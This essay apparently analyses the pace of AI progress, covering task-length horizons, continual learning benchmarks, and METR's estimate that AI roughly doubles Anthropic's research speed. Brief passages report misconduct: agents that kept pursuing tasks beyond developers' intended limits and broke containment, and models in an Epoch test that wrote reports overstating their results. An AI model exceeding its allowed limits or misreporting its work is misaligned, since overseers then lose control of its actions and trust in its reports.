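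The 80% figure may make agents look worse than they are. Some requests are impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete without asking questions. If these made up more than a fifth of requests at every task length, even a perfect worker would succeed less than 80% of the time and so have an 80% horizon of zero. Naam discusses this objection in a reply to critics, along with the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of the two companies he studied. Few people know how often a skilled new employee would succeed at the same internal tasks, and without that comparison it is hard to tell whether failures come from weak agents or bad assignments. The slow growth is also hard to interpret, because employees may hand over more awkward work as agents improve, and four months is a short period.

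Still, impossible requests probably don't explain the whole difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability. So although METR's figures are good evidence of rapid progress on long, well-specified tasks, they greatly overstate how much ordinary work an employer could leave to an agent.

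### Are companies buying longer horizons with more computation?

An agent can often finish a longer task if it writes more, checks more and tries more approaches, all of which cost money. Ord suspects that this extra computation has driven much of the recent progress. If so, progress should slow once each task becomes too expensive, and the length of tasks that agents can finish could go back to growing at its pre-2024 rate.

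METR does not hold the cost of an attempt constant. It checks whether each model had a large enough token budget, so its results are closer to a measure of what a model can do at any price than of what it can do at a fixed one. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes Ord's explanation, and a reader there suggests testing whether the cost of the tasks is doubling faster than their length.

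Comparing an agent's cost with a person's makes sense because people also cost more when a task takes longer. At $100 an hour, a person costs $1,200 for a 12-hour task. Suppose an agent does it for $60, or 5% of that. If the agent's costs doubled every three months while horizons doubled every four, then after a year it would be doing tasks eight times as long at 16 times the cost, which would be 10% of what a person would cost. At that rate, the agent would take more than four years to become as expensive as the person. If costs and horizons doubled at the same pace, AI could take on longer tasks without becoming more expensive relative to people.

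Falling prices also help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year. If that holds and horizons grow tenfold a year, an agent's token use per task would have to grow more than 40-fold a year before its cost rose faster than a person's. This calculation is generous, because tokens from the newest and largest models may not get cheaper that quickly.

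Some companies are spending heavily. Udinmwen reports that researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of coding-agent computation in a day, far more than most researchers earn in a day. But this pays for many agents working at once, so it doesn't show what one long task costs. Extra computation probably explains part of the growth in horizons. It could explain most of the growth and then run out only if the cost per task were rising much faster than task length.

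### Is finishing a long task the same as having agency?

Some sceptics have argued that language models lack agency in a deeper sense, meaning the ability to choose goals, keep track of them and pursue them through unexpected difficulties. An agent could complete a month-long assignment without deciding for itself what was worth doing.

According to a "bear case" that circulated online in early 2025, language models were not learning agency at all. Researchers had found years earlier that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, so pretrained models clearly had some ability to reason. But nobody had found a comparable prompt that turned a pretrained model into a determined agent. On this view, if larger networks were going to learn agency from text, they should have done so by GPT-4, yet GPT-4 seemed to be a more capable version of GPT-3.5 with the same basic weaknesses.

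Critics replied that prompts had not produced long reasoning either. When asked to think step by step, models gave a short explanation, but they did not try an approach, recognise a dead end and avoid similar ones afterwards. They began to do this only after RL on checkable tasks. Researchers then found that training a pretrained model on about a thousand examples could produce the same behaviour. The failure to find a prompt that produced agency was therefore weak evidence that further training could not produce it.

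The 2026 evidence on persistence strongly favours the critics. According to Cotra, by February agents had completed well-specified software projects that would have taken people weeks or months, though not perfectly. Claude showed similar persistence in its work on the Riemann hypothesis, although a person had to tell it to try again. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which agents persisted with assigned tasks beyond the limits their developers intended. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that companies often did not know their agents had broken containment.

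Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, longstanding critics of AI companies' claims, argue instead in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review that the hacking incidents mainly show poor security, and that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from a company to its product (*「超知能」近づく？*, 2026). They have a point about who is to blame, but poor security does not explain why an agent kept going when it met an obstacle. The incidents are still weak evidence that agents choose their own goals, because people had given them the tasks.

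AI may not need goals of its own to automate research. A company can supply the goal, such as a better training method, just as it does for its employees. But the agent must break that goal into good smaller ones and recognise when one is no longer worth pursuing. This depends more on judgement than on persistence, and AI is much weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

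OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

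Progress on that kind of judgement will be harder to track than progress on software tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. Longer projects also give an agent more chance to use what it discovers along the way, so how far time horizons can grow may depend on whether AI can retain what it learns from experience.

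## Can they learn from experience as people do?

People retain much of what they learn at work, which is why an employee is usually more useful after six months than on the first day. Most language models lack this kind of continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model by default begins each conversation with no memory of the last one.

### Four ways to retain experience

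Suppose an engineer joins a firm whose billing program rounds every amount twice. This looks like a mistake, and nobody has written down that the reports the firm sends to its bank depend on it. In her first week, she removes one of the roundings and the reports break. By her sixth month, she knows hundreds of such facts. She has also developed a feel for the code, so she can often guess what a proposed change will break, even in parts she has never read.

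An AI agent in her job could make the same repair, see the failed test and leave the rounding alone for the rest of the session. The error message stays in its context window and affects everything the model writes next. Researchers call this in-context learning. It can work from a single example, but the context window fills up. If the agent reads and writes 500,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens holds two days of work, while six months of work would take more than 60 million tokens.

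The agent could also write "the double rounding is deliberate" in a file that its software loads or searches in later sessions. This works well for facts, provided the agent identifies which ones are worth noting and finds the note when it is needed. It works less well for conveying a feel for the code, which even the engineer couldn't fully write down.

The AI company could also collect records of the agent's work and train the next version of the model on the useful ones. The knowledge would be in the weights and take up no space in the context window. But the next version may be months away, and the firm using the agent may not want to share its code. The AI company also has little reason to teach a model with millions of users how one firm rounds numbers. It could instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for that firm alone.

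Finally, the agent's weights could change after every task or every night. This comes closest to what happens in the engineer's brain, but it is hard to do safely. A network trained on something new tends to lose older abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The system would also have to select which experiences to learn from. If it wrongly learned that a failing test didn't matter, it could repeat that mistake in all its later work.

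| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | What the agent has after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends or the software shortens the text | The last few days of work |
| Notes and retrieval | Files outside the model | As long as the firm keeps the files | A large handbook, but the same model as on the first day |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, every few months | Until later training erases it | One or two updates, if the firm shares its records |
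| Continuous weight updates | The weights, after each task or day | Until later training erases it | A model shaped by the whole six months |

Today's agents rely mostly on context and notes to learn from experience. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes models as "largely static" once deployed.

### How much context and notes help

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents get better over a series of related tasks. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering the layout helps. Halfway through, the test renames tables and changes formats, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong. The other five series include working on a codebase,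 forecasting disease outbreaks and playing poker.

A strong model might do well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each agent with no memory of earlier tasks and compared the two scores:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with experience. An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with the simplest method, which kept the whole history in the context window. It gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with the full history and 7.8% with notes, while a system that automatically stored and retrieved memories did about as well as the full history.

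The top agent gained almost nothing on the codebase series, which was the most like the engineer's job. In the database series, agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the scores are probably out of date. But each series contained only tens of tasks, and an agent working for six months could not keep its full history in its context window. It would have to depend more on notes, which worked less well than full history in this test.

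### EdgeBench: learning within one long project

Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied much longer work in *EdgeBench*. Their team at the Chinese company ByteDance assembled 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. The tasks take human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents worked for at least 12 hours. They could test their work without limit, and could also submit it to a hidden judge that returned scores or comments.

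In one task, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the raw data. It made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. After its first efforts stalled, it used the judge's feedback to find the weakest part of its analysis and concentrated on that. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100.

Progress on single tasks was uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The average over all the tasks, however, followed a smooth curve, which the researchers call a log-sigmoid law. It has the same shape as the ScaleRL curve for RL training, with hours of work in place of GPU-hours:

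S = Smax ÷ (1 + (tmid ÷ t)^β)

S is the best score so far after t hours, Smax is the ceiling, tmid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating a task as a network of connected parts. Each part the agent solves helps it to solve others, but fewer and fewer remain:

rate of progress = β × share solved × share unsolved

They measure this rate against the logarithm of time, because they assume that each further step in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed.

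Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs to within about one point. The same shape fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18 tasks. Other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the flattening is better established than the exact formula.

Claude Opus 4.8's improvement slowed substantially as it worked, with average scores of 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. Those scores fit a curve with a ceiling of about 54, and the model reached half of that in about 50 minutes. On that curve, working for 72 hours instead of 12 would add only about 2.5 points. Working for six months would add hardly anything more, whereas an engineer is often still improving after that long.

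An agent's best score so far can never fall, and it can rise through luck alone. To check for this, the researchers compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. It scored 43.0 when it worked continuously but only 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best, so it was making use of its experience. On 42 tasks, the agent also scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although it could save files in both cases.

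Newer models also learn faster. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. A model from April 2026 improved about eight times as much as one from September 2025, and among leading models the improvement doubled roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions raised the score, so they weren't just submitting more often. But the sample of tasks is small, and on a 100-point scale the improvement can't keep doubling for long.

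The agents did all this learning with frozen weights. Each run started with the same model and covered a single task, so EdgeBench measures how skilfully an agent uses context and files within one project. It doesn't test whether working on one project makes the agent better at the next. Carrying lessons between projects matters a lot in most jobs, but it may matter less in research that takes a few days and produces a program or proof that anyone can use afterwards.

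### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Language models are trained on text by people who were learning, so the models might pick up the ability to learn as well. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that they can't acquire it this way.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that teaches itself the video game Breakout. It starts with random moves and improves over a million steps because a rule adjusts its weights after each step. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict every one of the program's moves, from its first attempts to expert play, and then freezes the transformer. The transformer could probably play like a beginner or an expert. If the original program kept training, it could discover strategies that never appeared in those moves, but Byrnes expects that the frozen transformer would not.

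The original improves through a long sequence of weight changes, each building on the ones before. The copy can't change its weights, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in the temporary calculations it makes as it reads the record. Each time it chooses a move, those calculations must fit into a fixed number of layers. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the original learning rule, but training a transformer finds only the best imitation its layers can compute. Byrnes argues that, in practice, the only way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and that the learning then comes from the algorithm that changes the weights rather than from imitation.

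Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A model may be able to imitate a student who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and the same student after a month of study. It does not follow that the model can learn the subject as the student did. He also imagines a model whose training text contains no linear algebra. He predicts that if a user put several textbooks on the subject into its context window, it could not answer hard questions that went beyond them. The concepts build on each other, so a reader must understand matrices before eigenvectors. A person can spend weeks mastering one concept before moving to the next, but a model whose weights are frozen has to work out everything afresh for each token it writes.

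Critics reply that a model can write its reasoning down. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and build on that explanation later. RL could train it to write better explanations and to notice when it hasn't understood something. Byrnes answers that such notes only add to the textbook, and the model still reads them with the same weights. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the disagreement remains open.

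Byrnes also doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. He accepts that a frozen model might reproduce about as much learning as a person does in a minute. His argument is about imitation, and current models are also trained with a great deal of RL. However, RL doesn't give a transformer more layers. He sets aside systems that repeatedly retrain on their own work, because there the training program does the learning, but he doubts that they could keep inventing useful concepts. He expects lasting learning to come from a more brain-like kind of AI.

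If Byrnes is right, the consequences depend on how many new concepts a job requires. The engineer's rounding rule fits easily in a note because the model already understands rounding. Founding a new branch of mathematics is much closer to his thought experiment. AI research probably falls between the two. One critic argues that the field's main concepts are already well developed, and that AI could therefore find many improvements without learning anything as deep as linear algebra.

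### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Patel objected to the practice tasks AI companies were buying. He argued that practice with programs such as Excel is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, they are still far from general intelligence.

He illustrated the problem with a conversation between an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that AI companies could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and most jobs involve many small judgements of this kind, which change from day to day. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for each judgement.

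One reply is that it is more efficient to teach common skills once than to make every copy learn them. Patel agreed for using web browsers and command lines, but thought people underestimated how much of a job is specific to one company. He also rejected the idea that automated researchers would solve the problem first, because they would have to discover how to learn robustly without being able to do it themselves. He has since changed his mind about this.

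The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company can make money from a model that uses Excel well this year even if it expects a later model to learn Excel unaided, so its spending is weak evidence of what it expects. The practice on many tasks that Patel considered pointless may also help models become good at learning on the job, because an agent that has to complete long, unfamiliar tasks during RL earns more reward if it uses feedback well. EdgeBench found that newer models do use feedback better.

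Context and notes might then be enough for many jobs. An agent could work from a very long context for a few months, and the company could then train the next model on the agent's successes. The biologist could explain her slides to an agent much as she would to a new assistant. But the agent might still not recognise macrophages reliably, because some skills take practice as well as explanation.

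### Could AI set its own practice?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, proposes automating the practice by having AI write the tasks. He thinks current models acquire deep skills only through RL on checkable tasks, and that the main limit is the number of tasks people can write. He estimates that a gigawatt of computing power costs about $12 billion a year, or $3 billion for three months. If a million output tokens cost $10, that pays for 300 trillion tokens. A task with 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each uses 320,000 tokens, so a company could afford nearly a billion tasks, which is more than people could ever write. AI might be able to write that many.

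In the billing program, for example, software could put back each bug the firm has fixed, ask the model to repair it and score the repair with the firm's own tests. If the firm has fixed 5,000 bugs, the attempts would take 1.6 billion tokens, or about $16,000 at Nesov's price. Updating the weights would cost extra, but the total could still be well below an engineer's salary for six months. The model would get practice on this particular codebase, with lasting changes to its weights.

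Nesov expects companies to automate practice first during the training of new models. Automating it for each customer after release is harder, because a single workplace offers fewer examples and millions of people share the same weights. He thinks the continual learning that companies release soon will probably be no stronger than in-context learning, which can't make a model as good at chess as the best humans.

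The method also needs a check that runs without people. The billing program has tests, but the slides have no answer key until the biologist labels them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, and his former student Khurram Javed raise a broader objection. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep learning from what happens to it. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. Their objection is more serious for the slides than for the billing program, because practice on the billing program would use the real code.

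### Changing the weights during use

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi et al., 2026) compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness and the immediate present but form no new lasting memories. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, propose that a model alternate between using new information and consolidating it. In their design, some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. During "sleep", the system activates unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts have learned, so new knowledge doesn't have to overwrite old knowledge. It then generates its own practice material and uses RL to rehearse. The researchers report that this helped in tests of learning facts, learning from a few examples and handling long texts, all of which are much narrower than a job.

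Other groups are working on faster updates. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has trained a separate network that reads a document and immediately produces an adapter containing its information. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights. The researchers gave the model a broken version of itself to repair, and larger models did better. Downes thinks people may later see the paper as a major turning point. But repairing a model means returning it to an earlier state, whereas a new employee has to acquire new abilities.

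Experts disagree about how long this will take. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a training method he helped to develop. In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but thought that matching human learning might take another five to ten years. He compared this progress to that of in-context learning, which was already impressive in GPT-3 and has kept improving since.

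AI could also have an advantage over people, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. Patel describes agents that do different jobs and bring their experience back to a shared model. He expects diminishing returns, since the second thousand AI consultants would add far less new knowledge than the first. Still, a model that learned from each job much more slowly than a person does could learn from thousands of jobs at once.

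## Can AI take over AI research, and how much does that speed progress?

AI might be able to do much of AI research without first learning on the job as people do. The leading companies already use their models for a large share of this work. For the route to superhuman AI, it matters how much this speeds up AI progress and whether that speedup leads to further speedups.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

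The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the AI news site Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

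The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

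The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, which makes recent gains harder to measure.

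METR combined this trend with the rest of its evidence and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

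Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic gains and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway.

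Anthropic's own figures had come close to METR's some months earlier. In August the company published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Doubling the earlier pace is also a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed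 in current ones.

So far, the acceleration comes from people working with AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at the company described "signs of life".

### How 2x becomes 1.7x

AI caused only part of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimate from METR's two figures that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

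A short calculation gives nearly the same number. Speed-ups from different causes multiply, so we can split a factor of 2 into an AI part and a part for everything else by dividing up the exponent:

AI-driven acceleration = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

everything else = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

The two parts multiply to 2. If we start from the benchmark trend of 1.9 instead, the AI part is 1.67. If we take 80% of the extra progress, it is 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference.

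The result depends much more on the inputs. AI's part is a factor of only about 1.23 if Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4 if it is three times as fast. If progress has doubled but AI accounts for only half of the change, AI's part is 1.41.

Even so, 1.7 was far above what people who study this had expected. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who made the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast, had put the chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November at less than 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

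### Why researchers must speed up by more than progress does

Suppose AI let every researcher at a company work four times as fast. AI progress would not become four times as fast, because researchers also need chips on which to test their ideas, and because some progress comes from bigger training runs and not from ideas at all. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out Greenblatt's simple model of this. All its quantities are multiples of what they would have been without AI:

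algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

overall progress = ⅔ × algorithmic progress + ⅓

The first line is a production function, an economist's formula for how inputs combine into output. If labour and experimental compute both double, algorithmic progress doubles. If only one doubles, the gain is smaller. The second line assumes that better algorithms supply two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up, supply the rest.

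With researchers four times as fast and no extra chips, algorithmic progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, the company would need researchers about 5.3 times as fast. For an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7, it would need them to be about 3.7 times as fast.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, which strongly affect how much uplift is needed to double overall progress. An uplift of 3.7 would be enough if labour's exponent were 0.7, but it would have to be about 21 if the exponent were 0.3, meaning that experiments mattered much more than researchers. Redwood Research puts the required uplift in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8.

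In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that the necessary uplift grows over time. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments are equally important, the labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine. But a company that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster. To stay at the new pace without extra chips, it needs more and more labour, and it can't hire people that quickly. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift might be about ten after several months of fast progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

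Cotra compares an uplift of ten in this sense to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a much larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Greenblatt similarly asks how many times faster all the employees would have to work, in meetings and thinking as well as coding, for the company to be as well off without AI.

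People often judge how much AI raises their productivity by how much faster it completes a task, even when they wouldn't have done the task without it. For example, a researcher might have an agent build a web page to display the results of an experiment. Building the page by hand would have taken three days, but without AI the researcher would have just looked at a table of numbers. Counting this as three days saved makes the uplift look much larger than it is.

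### How much faster are the researchers?

In a March 2026 survey, the median Anthropic employee reported a fourfold increase in output. By October the figure had reached 12-fold in informal polls on the company's messaging system, where staff chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial with the AI tools of early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are far better now, and Anthropic's staff have much more practice with them, but the trial is still a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on opinion.

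Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, based an estimate of AI's uplift on how much code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a production function like Greenblatt's gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

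That formula assumes a certain balance between code and other work, but Kwa found that the balance hardly matters once we know how much code people produce. If code were useless without a matching amount of thinking and planning, researchers would move time from coding to that other work. Coding originally took only half their time, so they could at most double the other work and would have no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, so code must have considerable value of its own. Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions.

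The amount of useful code may have grown less than eightfold, though. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable jobs. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and AI helps less with the most important code, the uplift falls to about two. Researchers also have agents write things they barely need. But the estimate leaves out tasks other than coding, which AI probably helps with too. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

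Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the larger self-reports can't be right. He used an uplift of seven in his own explanation of METR's findings, then worked out that a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

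The percentages follow from the production function. If working seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many people, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, the company could do the same work with one researcher in 49, or 2% of its staff. This speedup is worth as much as having nearly eleven times as many chips, since 7^0.55 is about 10.8^0.45.

OpenAI asked its staff this kind of question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

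The result of that survey understates the full effect of AI because the researchers were valuing an improvement over GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding, rather than over having no assistant. The survey also concerns a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much.

A randomised experiment suggests a larger gain between one model and the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was narrow and had a clear score, which suits AI, and the hours exclude time spent waiting. But because everyone did the same task, the speed-up can't come from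 people choosing jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

This table puts the estimates through Greenblatt's formula, with experimental compute unchanged.

| Estimate | Basis | Labour uplift | Overall acceleration it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, for Mythos Preview | Greenblatt's best guess | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Survey | 4 | 1.8 |
| Kwa, second quarter of 2026 | Amount of code | about 2.5 | 1.4 |
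| OpenAI staff | Compute or colleagues they would give up | 1.3 over GPT-5.2 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Emoji polls | 12 | 2.9 |

The October figure implies more acceleration than METR found, so either the staff exaggerate or the formula gives labour too much weight. With labour's exponent at 0.3, an uplift of 12 would imply an acceleration of about 1.7, the AI Futures Project's figure. This agreement is weak evidence, because an uplift of 3.7 with Greenblatt's preferred exponent gives the same result. We can't tell from the overall rate of progress whether Anthropic's researchers are extremely fast but short of chips, or only moderately fast with plenty of them.

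### Did extra chips do part of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the acceleration. It did not rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks could explain much of the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its earlier trend implied, Greenblatt's formula gives 2^0.45, or 1.37, times the algorithmic progress. Overall progress would then be 1.24 times as fast, even without any help from AI.

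With that much extra compute, doubling overall progress would require a labour uplift of three instead of 5.3. An uplift of three is much closer to Kwa's estimate than to the emoji poll results.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic has almost certainly bought this extra compute, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. In a follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he assumes that experimental compute grew in proportion to the labour uplift, which puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Greenblatt's model, overall progress doubles when labour and experimental compute are both 2.5 times their trend. The increase in labour alone would have made progress 1.44 times as fast, which is 44% of the gain.

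Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, disagrees about the facts. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he writes that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. Public data can't settle this. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes training and serving customers as well as experiments, so a company could keep to its spending trend and still double its experimental compute by moving chips from other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. A few years of those figures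 would help considerably in answering Tadepalli.

METR saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, and it may have had good reasons for its 80%. Also, if Anthropic moved chips to experiments only because AI had made its researchers better at using them, then AI is partly responsible for the results of those experiments. Whether to give AI that credit is mostly a matter of definition when judging past progress, but it matters more when predicting future progress, because a company can move chips to experiments only until it has none left to move, whereas better AI may keep making researchers faster.

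Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many others had thought was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger internal models to help with research. Its recent Gemini models have caught up on many public benchmarks, even though its research automation results look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR found at Anthropic. If AI assistance were already decisive, the companies with the best assistants should be widening their lead. This evidence is fairly weak, since Google has a great deal of computing power and a company's best internal models can be well ahead of its public ones. But it suggests that better AI research assistants do not yet give a company a lead that rivals can't close.

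### What AI can do when it runs the research

Estimates from inside companies mix AI's contribution with that of the people who direct it. Three tests from 2026 separate them more clearly.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so coding skill could not explain the result. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited human experts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

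Choosing better experiments helps when chips are scarce. If a company could get 2.3 times as much out of every experiment, that would count as 2.3 times the experimental compute in Greenblatt's formula, and algorithmic progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. It is uncertain whether the advantage would carry over to a leading company, whose best people may be better than the recruited experts. They also know the company's own systems and work on questions that take months.

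Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) set a harder problem, asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

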